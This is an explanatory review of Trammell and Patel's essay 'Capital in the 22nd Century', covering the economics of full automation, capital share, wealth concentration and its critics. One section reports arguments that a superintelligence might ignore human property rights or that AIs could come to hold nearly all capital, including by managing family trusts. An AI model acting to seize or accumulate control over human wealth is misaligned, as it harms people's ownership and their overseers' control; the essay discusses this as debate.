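# "Capital in the 22nd Century": Trammell and Patel's essay on AI and inequality

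## What the essay claims and the economics behind it

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) is an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about what would happen to income and wealth if machines could do all work. The title refers to *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the 2013 book in which the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow as the rich accumulate capital. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, but that his argument will probably hold in the future.

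Trammell and Patel argue that inequality from accumulating capital has until now corrected itself because capital needed workers. When the rich accumulated machines, workers became scarcer relative to machines, which raised wages and lowered the return on each machine. Machines that need no workers would remove that correction. Nearly all income would go to the owners of capital, and in time approximately everything would belong to whoever was richest at the transition, or to those of their heirs who saved most and invested for the long run. Trammell and Patel see essentially one remedy, a global and highly progressive tax on capital. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) summarises the essay as two claims, that labour's share of income will go to zero and that, given this, only such a tax can keep inequality from growing extreme.

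The essay came out on 29 December 2025 on Trammell's Substack newsletter, *Philosopher count*. Patel cross-posted it with a note in which he pictured the descendants of today's most patient AI investors "controlling all the galaxies". Commentators often put Patel's name first. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, for example, introduced the essay's subject as something Patel had considered "alongside Philip Trammell". After publication, Trammell and Patel added a passage on consumption taxes on 3 January 2026, corrected a figure for American wealth inequality on 6 January, and defined their central term on 9 January.

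Trammell was then a postdoctoral economist at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, working on growth and AI with Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones. He restated the thesis in March 2026 on Forethought's podcast *Will automation cause runaway inequality*. By June, when Patel interviewed him, he was head of economics at Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and a research scholar at Stanford.

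### Income shares and the elasticity of substitution

In the essay, capital means everything productive other than human labour, including a barber's chair and scissors, factory equipment, AI and robots. An economy's income goes either to workers as wages or to the owners of capital. The fractions they receive are called the labour share and the capital share. In developed countries, the capital share has historically ranged from 20 to 40 percent.

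The capital share determines how much the ownership of capital matters for incomes. Trammell and Patel point out that two private firms produce 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, which contributes very little to income inequality because carrots account for a tiny part of total income. Concentrated ownership of capital would likewise contribute little if the capital share were tiny. So it matters whether the share rises or falls when the rich accumulate capital faster.

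As capital accumulates, each unit of it earns less, since a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. Capital's share of income rises if the increase in the amount of capital outweighs the fall in what each unit earns. Trammell and Patel illustrate this with a desert where a few people own all the oases and live well by selling water. One owner gains by digging a new oasis. But if all of them dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that their combined income is lower than when they started, and the benefit goes to everyone who drinks the water.

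Economists measure the balance of these effects with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, which expresses how easily capital replaces labour. The standard production function that contains it is

Y = [a·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y is output, K capital, L labour, and a is a constant between zero and one. In a competitive market a unit of capital earns what one more unit would add to output, which works out as a·(Y/K)^(1/σ). A unit of labour likewise earns (1−a)·(Y/L)^(1/σ). Multiply each by its quantity, divide one by the other, and Y drops out:

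capital income / labour income = [a/(1−a)] × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ).

When σ is above 1, the exponent is positive, so more capital per worker raises the capital share, and economists call capital and labour gross substitutes. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so more capital per worker lowers the share, and the two are gross complements. When σ is exactly 1, the amount of capital per worker does not affect the share.

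Suppose the capital share starts at one third, so that capital income is half of labour income, and capital per worker then rises 100-fold while technology stands still. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, the ratio drops from 0.5 to 0.005, and the capital share ends near 0.5 percent. At σ = 2 the exponent is one half, the ratio rises tenfold to 5, and the share ends at about 83 percent. The same function also gives output, wages and the return on capital:

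| σ | Capital share after | Output per worker | Wage | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | × 1.5 | × 2.2 | ÷ 4,500 |
| 1 | 33% | × 4.6 | × 4.6 | ÷ 22 |
| 2 | 83% | × 16 | × 4 | ÷ 2.5 |

Wages rise in every row. At σ = 2, workers earn four times what they did, but their share of income falls from two thirds to one sixth because capital income grows 40-fold. A collapsing labour share therefore means that labour income falls relative to capital income, which can happen while pay rises. In the top row, where σ = 0.5, even an infinite amount of capital would raise output per worker by no more than half, a limit economists call a bottleneck.

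Trammell and Patel call these cases "Baumol" and "Jevons". In the Baumol case, AI makes many things cheap, people spend the savings on whatever still needs human labour, and the labour share could even increase. In the Jevons case, robots stay useful however many there are, and the share of income paid to their owners rises towards 100%.

### Piketty's reading of history and the case against it

Piketty started by observing that the rich save more and earn higher returns, and Trammell and Patel agree. He also expected slower growth to raise the ratio of capital to income. In the long run, that ratio equals the saving rate divided by the growth rate, so a country that saves 10 percent of its income ends up with capital worth five years of income if it grows at 2 percent a year, and ten years if it grows at 1 percent. Neither mechanism raises the capital share unless σ is above one, and Piketty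 inferred from the historical record that it was.

Piketty (2015) reports in *About Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that private wealth in Europe was worth six to seven years of national income before the First World War, two to three years in the 1950s, and five to six years by 2000–2010. If capital and labour were complements, capital's share of income should have risen when capital was scarce in the mid-century, but in Britain and France it fell. In the simplest model, with one good and perfect competition, capital and its share of income can move together only if σ is somewhat above one.

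Trammell and Patel call this Piketty's only evidence, which is a bit ungenerous, because Piketty and his co-author Gabriel Zucman also had data from eight developed economies showing that the ratio of capital to income and the capital share had both risen in recent decades. Still, Trammell and Patel have a good deal to say against that evidence.

Trammell and Patel begin with the long stability of the capital share. If labour and capital are both necessary, spending on them grows in step, as spending on left and right shoes does. If capital could readily replace labour, centuries of rough stability would be a coincidence. Capital per worker has multiplied many times over, which, going by the table, should have wiped out the capital share at σ = 0.5. The standard explanation for why it didn't is that technology has also multiplied the effective number of workers. An invention that lets one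 person do the work of two counts as a doubling of L, and measured this way, labour has grown roughly in step with capital.

Direct estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour carry more weight. The essay cites a 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues, which covered 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017 and found that capital is not highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. In *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital* (2014), Rognlie reviewed 31 sources compiled by the economist Robert Chirinko and found an elasticity below one in 26 of them and a median of 0.52. Rognlie grants that the literature is muddled and that studies may miss substitution that takes decades, but the error would have to be large for Piketty's reading to hold.

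The direction of invention also suggests that labour was in short supply. In an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand equally productive robots, making the robots 1 percent more efficient is worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent more efficient, so inventors should concentrate on the robots. Historically, inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour instead.

The last historical argument concerns growth. With σ above one, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates but never goes below a floor (a third of its starting value, in the bottom row of the table). If that floor covers wear and tear, capital can keep growing by itself, as if factories built factories, and each technical advance would permanently speed up that growth. But frontier economies have grown at a fairly steady pace for centuries. This argument relies on theory more than the others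 do, and Trammell qualified it on 8 January 2026, saying he suspects that capital-driven growth might not accelerate, at least for a time, though he knows of nobody else who has formally modelled the possibility.

Trammell and Patel offer several possible explanations for the British and French figures. War had destroyed so much capital that, for a while, the survivors had the skills and technology to use new machines without the return on capital falling much. Governments also regulated capital unusually tightly in those years. Consumers may also have shifted their spending between industries that use more capital and industries that use less.

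Rognlie's reply is the most detailed. His first point concerns depreciation, the yearly loss of a machine's value. If capital yields 10 percent before depreciation and loses 5 percent a year, its net return is 5 percent. If the yield then falls by a tenth, to 9 percent, the net return falls by a fifth, to 4 percent. Because net returns fall proportionally more, the net elasticity is lower than the gross one. Piketty worked with net income, while nearly all the published estimates of σ are gross. On Rognlie's calibration, a net elasticity of 1.5 requires a gross elasticity of about 2.3, and 30 of the 31 sources are below 2. His second point concerns housing. In Piketty and Zucman's own data, housing accounts for nearly all of the long-term rise in capital relative to income and for more than all of the rise in the net capital share. Without housing, capital rises slightly relative to income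 while its share falls slightly. Those changes are too small to establish a low elasticity, but excluding housing removes the pattern from which Piketty inferred a high one.

Trammell and Patel have the stronger case on the history, but Piketty had already moved away from the view they criticize. In a working paper with Zucman, he supposed that the elasticity of substitution was possibly much less than one in the 18th and 19th centuries and rose above one only later, whereas the essay attributes to him the claim that capital has been highly substitutable for hundreds of years. In *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution* (2016), he wrote that an elasticity above one is "not my favored interpretation of the evidence". He preferred an explanation with several sectors, changing real estate prices and shifts in bargaining power, but added that robots might make high substitution important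 in the future. He is therefore fairly close to Trammell and Patel on the future, which is their main concern.

### What r > g does and does not imply

Many people know Piketty's book by the shorthand r > g, meaning that the return on capital exceeds the growth rate of the economy. The expression does not appear in Trammell and Patel's essay. Their argument depends on an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one, which sends income to capital, and on lasting gaps in saving and returns, which concentrate capital in fewer hands.

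A return on capital above the growth rate (r > g) does not by itself make wealth more concentrated. Suppose every family owns the same amount of capital, the return is 5 percent and the economy grows at 1 percent. Each family can keep up with the economy by reinvesting one fifth of its capital income and spending the rest. If they all do this, they stay equal even though the return stays above the growth rate forever. The example is Piketty's. In the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Piketty (2015) described the idea that r > g makes wealth inequality increase indefinitely as a common simplification of his book. Capital can also become more concentrated when growth exceeds the return, as it did in some of Vilks's simulations in *On the Role of Luck for the Concentration of Capital*.

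For Piketty, the size of the gap between r and g matters because a wide gap magnifies inequality that comes from elsewhere. Families differ in how many children they have, whether they invest well or go bankrupt, and whether their heirs save or squander. The wider the gap, the more division and loss a fortune can survive. In his simulations, raising r − g from 2 to 3 percentage points increases the top 1 percent's share of wealth from around 20 to 30 percent to around 50 to 60 percent. Inequality is still limited in both cases, because some fortunes keep breaking up while others form.

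Piketty wrote that wealth inequality "will converge towards a finite level". Trammell and Patel misdescribe his view at the start of their essay, where they say he thought inequality tends to increase indefinitely until a shock, such as a large war or a prodigal son, resets it. The economist Morten Støstad objected that Piketty did not claim endless concentration.

The mistake damages the forecast less than it may seem to, because Piketty's ceiling holds only under certain conditions. Piketty measures inequality at the top with a coefficient b, the average wealth of people above some high threshold divided by that threshold. In the formula behind his simulations, 1/b falls in a straight line as r − g widens. His two results, b = 2.28 at a gap of 2 points and b = 3.25 at a gap of 3, imply that 1/b reaches zero, and b becomes infinite, at a gap of about 5.4 points. Trammell and Patel expect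 returns many times higher than 5 percent after automation, but growth would rise too, so it is hard to say how wide the gap would be. The ceiling also depends on the shocks, which they expect to weaken if AI produces a more stable world or gives people firmer control over the wealth they leave behind.

### What the authors mean by full automation

The whole forecast is conditional on full automation, which Trammell and Patel first defined precisely in a note added on 9 January 2026. Under their definition, it must be technologically feasible to automate every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital must be abundant. Labour would then no longer be necessary for producing what people value, though people might still work and their wages might be very high.

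The argument depends heavily on the phrase about close substitutes. Some jobs, such as giving an athletic or artistic performance, may be intrinsically human. The argument can hold even if machines never take these jobs over, provided that buyers find a machine-made alternative close enough that their spending does not shift sharply towards the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful. If so, an elasticity of substitution above one follows almost by definition. People who doubt that the labour share would reach zero mostly start by questioning whether buyers would behave this way.

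Nothing meets this standard yet. In the June interview with Patel, Trammell suggested looking at the whole supply chain, including the people who made the machines as well as those who run them. Measured this way, capital's share in American computer and electronic products is stable at around 50 percent. It would be 100 percent in a fully automated supply chain.

Trammell and Patel do not say when full automation will arrive, despite the essay's title. They cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate for machines able to do all human work was just after 2100, with a 25 percent chance by 2058. They argue on economic grounds that full automation will come eventually. If a machine that fully replaces a worker can be built at some price, however high, and wages keep growing, then wages will one day exceed that price and building the machine will become profitable.

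## Why the authors expect wealth to keep concentrating

If nearly all income goes to capital, income will be about as unequal as capital ownership, which is much more unequal than income is now. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Even if everyone held the same mix of assets, a capital share of 100 percent would raise the income Gini to around 0.75.

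In reality, people own different mixes of assets, and the difference hurts poorer owners. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, usually all or part of the family home. A cheap house doesn't help make computers, robots or energy, and the very rich won't bid for it as they might for a beautiful beach. Little of its value comes from the land itself. The median American house costs about $411,000, which would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of the price is for the building, which wears out, or for being close to other people, which Trammell and Patel expect to matter less. They acknowledge that land could eventually become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories start to fill the world.

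Companies stand to gain far more from automation than houses do. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, the next 40 percent own 6 percent, and the bottom half owns 1 percent. If holdings were equal within each of those groups, the Gini would be 0.9. The true figure must be higher, because treating holdings as equal within a group can only lower the Gini. Trammell and Patel are therefore wrong to warn that 0.9 is not a lower bound. Ownership of private start-ups is even more unequal.

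### Unequal saving and unequal returns

A very unequal starting point does not by itself make inequality grow. Trammell and Patel name four conditions under which it would level off after full automation: everyone faces the same tax rate, saves the same fraction of their income, and earns the same return, and nobody suffers a shock to their wealth. All fortunes would then grow at the same pace, and the income Gini would settle at a high level, perhaps 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

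Trammell and Patel expect saving rates and returns to stay unequal, and small differences in either compound over time. Suppose one fortune earns 10 percent a year and its owner reinvests 90 percent of that, so it grows by 9 percent. Another earns 7 percent and its owner reinvests 60 percent, so it grows by 4.2 percent. If they start out equal, the first is about 9.5 times as large after 50 years and 90 times as large after 100. The second owner also gets richer, since that fortune grows 61-fold over the century. Returns in a fully automated economy could be many times higher, and at ten times these rates, the 90-fold gap would open in under 16 years.

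The Gini coefficient captures little of this widening gap because it cannot exceed 1. Suppose the richest 1 percent start with their present 54 percent of shares, and their wealth grows at the faster rate while everyone else's grows at the slower one. They would own 92 percent after 50 years and 99 percent after 100. After that the Gini barely changes, but the ratio between a rich fortune and an ordinary one keeps multiplying by 90 every century, so "ever-increasing inequality" has to refer to that ratio.

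Some writers on AI and inequality expected the distribution of wealth to stay fixed. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that everyone will have about equally good AI investment advisers, so all fortunes will grow at the same rate and keep their relative sizes. This argument accounts for returns but not for saving. Astral Codex Ten also gives a counterexample: if money grows 1,000-fold in a year and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000, a person who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spends it all has only the next payment.

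The rich have historically saved a larger share of their income than the poor, but the argument doesn't depend on that pattern. It assumes only that some people will keep saving more than others, for whatever reason. Those people will end up among the richest, whether or not they started there, and if workers are no longer needed, the capital they accumulate will no longer raise anyone's wages.

Returns differ mainly because some investments have fixed costs, which large investors can spread over more money. Piketty found that the biggest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Much of each year's growth also comes from young companies that expand very fast by taking customers from established ones. These companies are usually private while they are growing this fast, so most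 of the gains go to founders, early employees and private investors.

Today, founders who start with little can become richer than the heirs of earlier founders. Trammell and Patel think this will end once AI does the work of entrepreneurs. The AI would be capital that someone owns, so the gains from a new company would go to whoever already had the money to back it.

### Private companies and the listings of 2026

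Trammell and Patel call the movement of growth into private markets the "privatization of returns". By their figures, private firms' share of American non-financial corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. The usual explanation is that companies increasingly consist of things outsiders can't easily value, such as unpublished technology. Large investors can pay experts to examine the technology in confidence, but small investors can't, so they offer less for the shares and the company has less reason to list on a stock exchange. Extreme inequality would further weaken the incentive to list, since a company gains little from access to the public's money if the public has hardly any.

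As an example, Trammell and Patel wrote that an American could not get direct exposure to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, through a 401(k), the usual workplace retirement account, "but the sultan of Oman can." The example became outdated after about six months. xAI merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX went public on 12 June and joined the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies that many funds copy, on 7 July. According to ABC News' *SpaceX joins the Nasdaq 100, clearing way for potential investment influx* (2026), its shares were almost certain to reach many people's 401(k) accounts soon.

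Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, followed in November and will join the same index on 21 December. Funds with more than $800 billion track the index, and market estimates suggest they will buy roughly $6 billion of Anthropic stock, less than 1 percent of their holdings (Inquisitr, *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected*, 2026).

Small investors can therefore now own both companies, but they own very little of them. Shortly before the listing, Vanguard expected only 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's shares to be available to the public at first (*Anthropic's IPO puts index rules in the spotlight*, 2026). Index funds weight a company by its available shares, so Vanguard estimated that Anthropic would make up 0.05 to 0.15 percent of its total US stock market fund. Someone with $100,000 in that fund would own $50 to $150 of Anthropic. The weight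 can rise as founders, staff and early investors sell. Funds that follow the S&P 500 index must wait at least 12 months to buy the shares, and longer if the company has not yet met a profit test.

Much of the growth had also already happened. Space Daily's *SpaceX is being fast-tracked into major stock indexes* (2026) put SpaceX's value at the offering near $1.77 trillion, and press reports before Anthropic's listing put its value at $1.0 to $1.5 trillion. Someone who bought SpaceX at the offer price would need it to reach almost $18 trillion to make ten times their money. SpaceX's listing made Musk the world's first trillionaire.

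The listings are evidence against the idea that the best investments will stay closed to the public indefinitely. SpaceX raised about $75 billion, so raising money from the public is evidently still worthwhile, and Nasdaq changed its rules in May to let very large new companies into its index sooner. But the listings also fit the account of young companies, since in both cases most people could buy shares only after the company had become one of the most valuable in the world. The next generation of companies would have to list much earlier in their growth to narrow the gap in returns permanently.

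Trammell has become fairly relaxed about whether ordinary people will be able to invest in the whole economy. In June 2026 he appeared with Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, on Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. Trammell said that private companies, excluding tiny firms, make up well under 20 percent of the American market by value, and predicted that buying a share of the whole economy would keep getting easier. Patel was more worried. He thought ordinary people might have been able to do so only for a brief period, from the invention of index funds until about five years ago.

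If Trammell is right, the argument is weaker but still implies that wealth will concentrate. In the example above, if both fortunes earned a 10 percent return and kept their original saving rates, there would still be a 16-fold gap between them after a century.

### Countries that start with little capital

Poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years. Rich countries need new technology to grow, whereas poor countries can import existing machines and methods for their underused workers to use. If machines don't need workers, a large workforce is no longer a reason to invest in a country. Trammell and Patel, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, conclude that incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital each country started with. A country with a twentieth of America's capital per person would continue to have about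 a twentieth of America's income per person.

Natural resources may help some countries, as oil already attracts data centres to the Gulf states. But owners of natural resources receive only about 5 percent of world income. Even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, they would probably not receive more than that from them for a long time. Foreigners also own much of the natural resources in these countries, including about half of South Africa's.

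When Patel asked what India or Nigeria should do, Imas said economists had neglected the question and described two possibilities. AI could be like electricity, where most of the benefit went to users rather than power companies. Almost every successful company would then profit from AI, and a country could share in the gains by buying a broad index of shares. Or AI could be like social media, where the platforms kept most of the profit. A country would then have to pick the right few companies in advance. Imas thought much depended on whether freely available models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones. He also had some hope that poor countries could leapfrog, as Nigeria did with mobile banking.

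Trammell would prioritize investing abroad, through a national fund or subsidies for citizens to buy shares, because he thinks high returns would turn small savings into a lot of consumption. He would still spend on education in case AI advances slowly. Patel doubted that the S&P 500 would be enough, and there is some support for this in the index's rules, which keep Anthropic out for at least a year.

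Buying the index would keep a poor country from falling further behind, but it would not restore catch-up growth. An investor who earns the average return and reinvests the same proportion of it as everyone else keeps the same share of world wealth. A country with almost no savings would therefore keep a share close to zero, though that might still make its people much richer than they are today.

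### Inheritance, patience and the Kelly rule

Wages currently narrow the wealth gap between young and old within a country, much as catch-up growth narrows the gap between poor and rich countries. People start with little, save from their pay and live on those savings in old age. By then, the capital they have built up is raising the next generation's wages. Without wages, what children own depends on how much wealth their parents have per child and how much of it the parents pass on. Trammell and Patel point out that a family that squandered its fortune could essentially never recover, because nobody in it could earn the money back.

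Trammell and Patel therefore expect the rich to look for ways to stop their heirs from spending their fortunes. Family trusts can already pay out slowly over generations, and AI agents may be better than people at sticking to a fixed policy. Charitable foundations would grow too, since American law requires them to spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year, and a foundation earning many times that could meet the requirement and still grow.

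The great industrial fortunes of the past did not take over the economy, which gives some reason to doubt that wealth will keep concentrating. Patel thinks the Rockefellers might be trillionaires if an earlier generation had been able to put the money in an index fund and leave it there. Imas objected that the great industrialists had tended to buy things and build libraries. "But that's because they die," Patel replied. Trammell added that some rich people have always wanted to accumulate without end, but their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Large families also divide fortunes, though Astral Codex Ten notes that this would only matter if all the very rich had many children. Even if 999 fortunes in a thousand are spent or divided, the remaining one can eventually exceed the rest combined if it grows faster than they do.

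Growing for that long also requires the right amount of risk. The Kelly rule is a formula for investing so as to maximise the expected logarithm of one's wealth, which in simple cases means the fastest long-run growth. Take a bet that doubles the stake with a probability of 60 percent and loses it otherwise. The rule is to stake 20 percent of one's wealth each time:

| Part of wealth staked | Average gain per bet | Typical long-run growth per bet |
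|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 4% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% |

The boldest strategy has the highest average result, but bettors who follow it usually end up with almost nothing, because a win followed by a loss turns $100 into $75. A few extraordinarily lucky bettors raise the average. The cautious bettor is safe but falls behind. After 500 bets, the Kelly bettor typically has about 300 times as much as the cautious one.

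Trammell and Patel apply this to the whole economy. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, and at least some people invest roughly by the Kelly rule, then over time it approaches certainty that those people will own at least 99 percent of the world, or any other share short of all of it. The result does not give a date. When they also account for differences in saving and returns, they expect the world to go to people who start out richest, save most, invest in a Kelly-like way and can bind themselves and their heirs to continue. They advise anyone who isn't rich but wants a noticeable share to take more risk than the Kelly rule recommends. They write that such a person will probably go bust but has no other hope of catching up.

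### Whether people would remain the owners

All of this assumes that the owners are human. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises and calls it "basic math". But he lists premises that Trammell and Patel never state: that humanity survives and thrives, that people keep most of the capital and make sensible decisions about it in a world of minds far more capable than their own, and that property claims hold indefinitely and at any scale, up to whole galaxies.

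Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the assumption about property. Zvi quotes him asking why a superintelligence would care about rights assigned by human legal systems, and comparing reliance on them to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon on an index card and waving it at the sea. Ben Thompson of Stratechery also found it odd that such capable AI would still be under human control and subject to 2025 property law.

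The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a different objection in a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay. He expects AIs to end up with the capital, and the human share to fall to roughly zero, even if the law stays in force. He argues that fast technological change creates new kinds of capital, that people cannot buy a representative share of things they don't understand, and that AIs would know more about what is worth buying. Zvi adds that if AIs may own property, the best investors among them will become richer than any human, but that barring them from owning it would make it hard for them to do business in an economy they largely run.

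Guive Assadi, who advocates letting AIs own property, thinks they would then respect human property even if they had no use for human workers, because seizing it could upset the capital markets they rely on (Filan 2026, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*). Zvi is unconvinced, because powerful groups have often expropriated rich but weak ones while respecting each other's property. Even if Assadi is right and people keep what they have, their share of total wealth could still shrink as AI fortunes grew faster.

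Trammell and Patel can answer that their claim is conditional. They wrote that they wanted to explore what follows from accepting Piketty's model of inequality in an economy driven by capital, without working in every other thought about advanced AI. That model applies only if ownership still means something. This is a fair answer to Yudkowsky, because a forecast about who will own the galaxies does not cover a world where ownership has lost its meaning. But the conditional claim is much weaker than others they have made. Their subtitle calls Piketty "probably right about the future", and Patel wrote in his note that full automation "will probably lead to ever-increasing inequality". Those statements are justified only if the condition itself is probable, and the essay contains no argument that it is.

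The answer does not work against Kulveit, because in his scenario ownership still matters and wealth still flows to whoever saves most and invests best, but the owners are AIs. Patel made a similar suggestion in June, that selection would favour AIs, or firms containing them, that grow and save the most. Trammell and Patel's own forecast includes a way this could happen. If an AI manages a family's trust and the heirs have no right to spend from it, the family owns the trust on paper but the AI makes nearly all the decisions about it.

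## Whether human work would keep a share of income

Wealth would concentrate in the way Trammell and Patel describe only if nearly all income went to capital. People arguing about that premise often confuse three claims: that wages fall, that the labour share falls, and that the labour share falls to zero. Trammell and Patel assert that the share falls to zero, but not that wages fall.

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell compares people among robots to Italians in the world economy. Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people alive, because they can specialise and trade, but the rest of the world earns far more in total. In the simplest models of automation, specialisation and trade raise wages in the same way, provided robots aren't better than people by the same proportion at every task.

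Trammell also points out that labor's share of income doesn't have to reach zero for his conclusions about inequality to hold. It could settle below 5 percent, or a few star entertainers could earn most of what was left. A critic therefore has to show that ordinary workers would keep a sizeable part of income.

### Whether capital would ever stop accumulating

The economist Brian Albrecht objected in January 2026 that Trammell and Patel jump from easy substitution of machines for workers to an extreme endpoint. He describes three scenarios. In the historical one, capital and labour complement each other and the capital share stays around 30 to 40 percent. In the transition scenario, machines replace workers easily and the capital share rises to perhaps 50, 60 or 70 percent, then stops because another machine no longer earns enough to be worth building. In the zero-labour scenario, another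 machine is always worth building, so capital grows without limit and labour's share falls towards zero.

Investors will keep adding machines only if the return covers depreciation plus whatever savers demand for putting off spending. Albrecht thinks advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 percent of its value a year, mostly because better models make it obsolete. If savers want another 3 percent, the return has to stay above 33 percent forever, however much capital already exists.

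A worked example supports his main point. Suppose σ is 2, the capital share starts at one third, and yearly output is worth a third of the capital stock. Capital then earns 11 percent a year before depreciation, and as it accumulates, the return falls towards a minimum of 3.7 percent. If machines lose 5 percent a year to wear and savers want a 3 percent return, new capital must earn at least 8 percent, so accumulation stops once capital per worker has roughly tripled. In the other rows of the table, the economy is ten times as productive with the same capital and labour, which raises the minimum return to 37 percent.

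| Productivity | Hurdle | Capital per worker stops at | Final capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8% | × 3 | 46% |
| × 10 | 8% | never stops | approaches 100% |
| × 10 | 33% | never stops | approaches 100% |
| × 10 | 40% | × 625 | 93% |

In the first row, workers keep more than half of income even though capital replaces labour easily. But in the last row, accumulation doesn't stop until workers have only 7 percent of income left.

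Albrecht's 33 percent is hard to defend as a permanent hurdle, because it is a percentage of a machine's cost, and obsolescence means that cost is falling. If a machine loses 30 percent of its value because an equally good one will sell for 30 percent less next year, next year's buyer needs to earn 30 percent less from it. After seven years at that rate, the same machine costs about 8 percent of its original price. A third of that is 2.7 percent of the original price, which is below the 3.7 percent floor in the example. If progress stops, obsolescence stops too, and the hurdle drops to wear plus impatience.

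Albrecht also mentions that a shortage of land could limit accumulation. That would be a better reason for accumulation to stop, but it wouldn't necessarily help workers. Land counts as capital in the essay, so rent on it would be part of the capital share.

He names one other route to a zero labour share, and here he makes a mistake. If capital and labour were perfect substitutes, he writes, labour would become worthless regardless of how much capital existed. The standard model of perfect substitutes is linear:

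Y = a·K + b·L.

If capital and labour are perfect substitutes, an extra worker adds the same amount to output however many machines there are, so the wage stays constant. Labour's share shrinks only because capital income grows. If the capital share starts at one third and capital grows 100-fold, labour's share falls to about 2 percent with wages unchanged. The share stops falling if capital stops growing, so even with perfect substitution it approaches zero only if capital keeps accumulating without limit.

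Labour could become worthless for other reasons. In the June interview, Patel suggested that firms might organise production around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. Trammell agreed that employing a human for even a tenth of a job could then reduce the speed or quality of the finished product.

### The demand for other people

Ben Thompson of Stratechery doubts that buyers would want machines to do everything. He is convinced that people will overwhelmingly prefer human lovers to robots, so courtship and the competition for status within it will support an economy of their own. Perfect gifts made by robots would not impress anyone there. He also expects AI art to make human art more valuable because a person made it. He is encouraging his daughter to pursue art, though he is also building up capital for her.

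Thompson finds it inconsistent to expect only the worse side of human nature to survive abundance. He argues that if people whose every material need is met still resent those who have more, they will also still want things from other people, which will give those people work.

His historical argument is weaker. Farming employed 81 percent of the American population in 1810 and 1 percent two centuries later, and people moved into jobs nobody had imagined, such as professional podcaster. Under full automation, though, machines could do the new jobs too, so new kinds of work would help workers only if customers insisted on a person. Podcasting is also an awkward example because one podcaster can serve millions of listeners, so in an economy of podcasters a few stars could easily earn nearly all the wages.

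Imas makes a broader case in *What will be scarce?* (April 2026). His "relational sector" covers everything whose value depends partly on a person being involved, including nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare and hospitality. He notes that Starbucks had the technology to replace baristas and spent years automating, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store.

Imas expects automation to push spending towards this sector by making people richer. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and less than 2 percent do today, because people can eat only so much and spent their extra income on other things. He relies on a study by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, which attributed over three quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households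 spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas accepts that labour's share may fall but claims it will stay substantial.

Part of his reasoning is that people's desire for things others can't have is never satisfied. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2024) found that people offered more for a product when the experimenters barred others from getting it. By Imas's account, offers roughly doubled, even though participants were anonymous and the exclusion was random.

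He and Graelin Mandel then tested whether AI weakens this effect. Participants bid real money for a physical art print. The experimenters told some of them that a person had made it and others that AI had, and described it as either the only copy or one of many (500, as Imas later recalled). Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of the human-made print and 21 percent to that of the AI-made one. In June, Imas said the number of copies made no difference for AI prints, which doesn't match his published figure.

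The experiment is decent evidence that people value uniqueness more when it comes from a person, but much weaker evidence about nurses or baristas, whom people don't hire for their rarity. Participants also didn't have to give up a better machine-made product to get the human one. Stanford GSB describes less encouraging evidence from a real market, a platform with nearly 500 million images and videos. Goldberg and Lam found that after AI images arrived there, buyers chose them over human-made ones and the number of human-made images fell dramatically. Imas could fairly reply that an advertiser buying a stock photo doesn't care who took it. Columbia Business School reports experiments in which people valued human-made art more than AI art, but gave it no extra value when AI wasn't mentioned. That premium could grow as AI art spreads, or fade once people stop comparing the two.

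### How scarcity could raise the labour share

Trammell gave the objection its most precise form in his March essay, before arguing against it. Suppose people consume goods made by capital, K, and services that only people can provide, L, and that their satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

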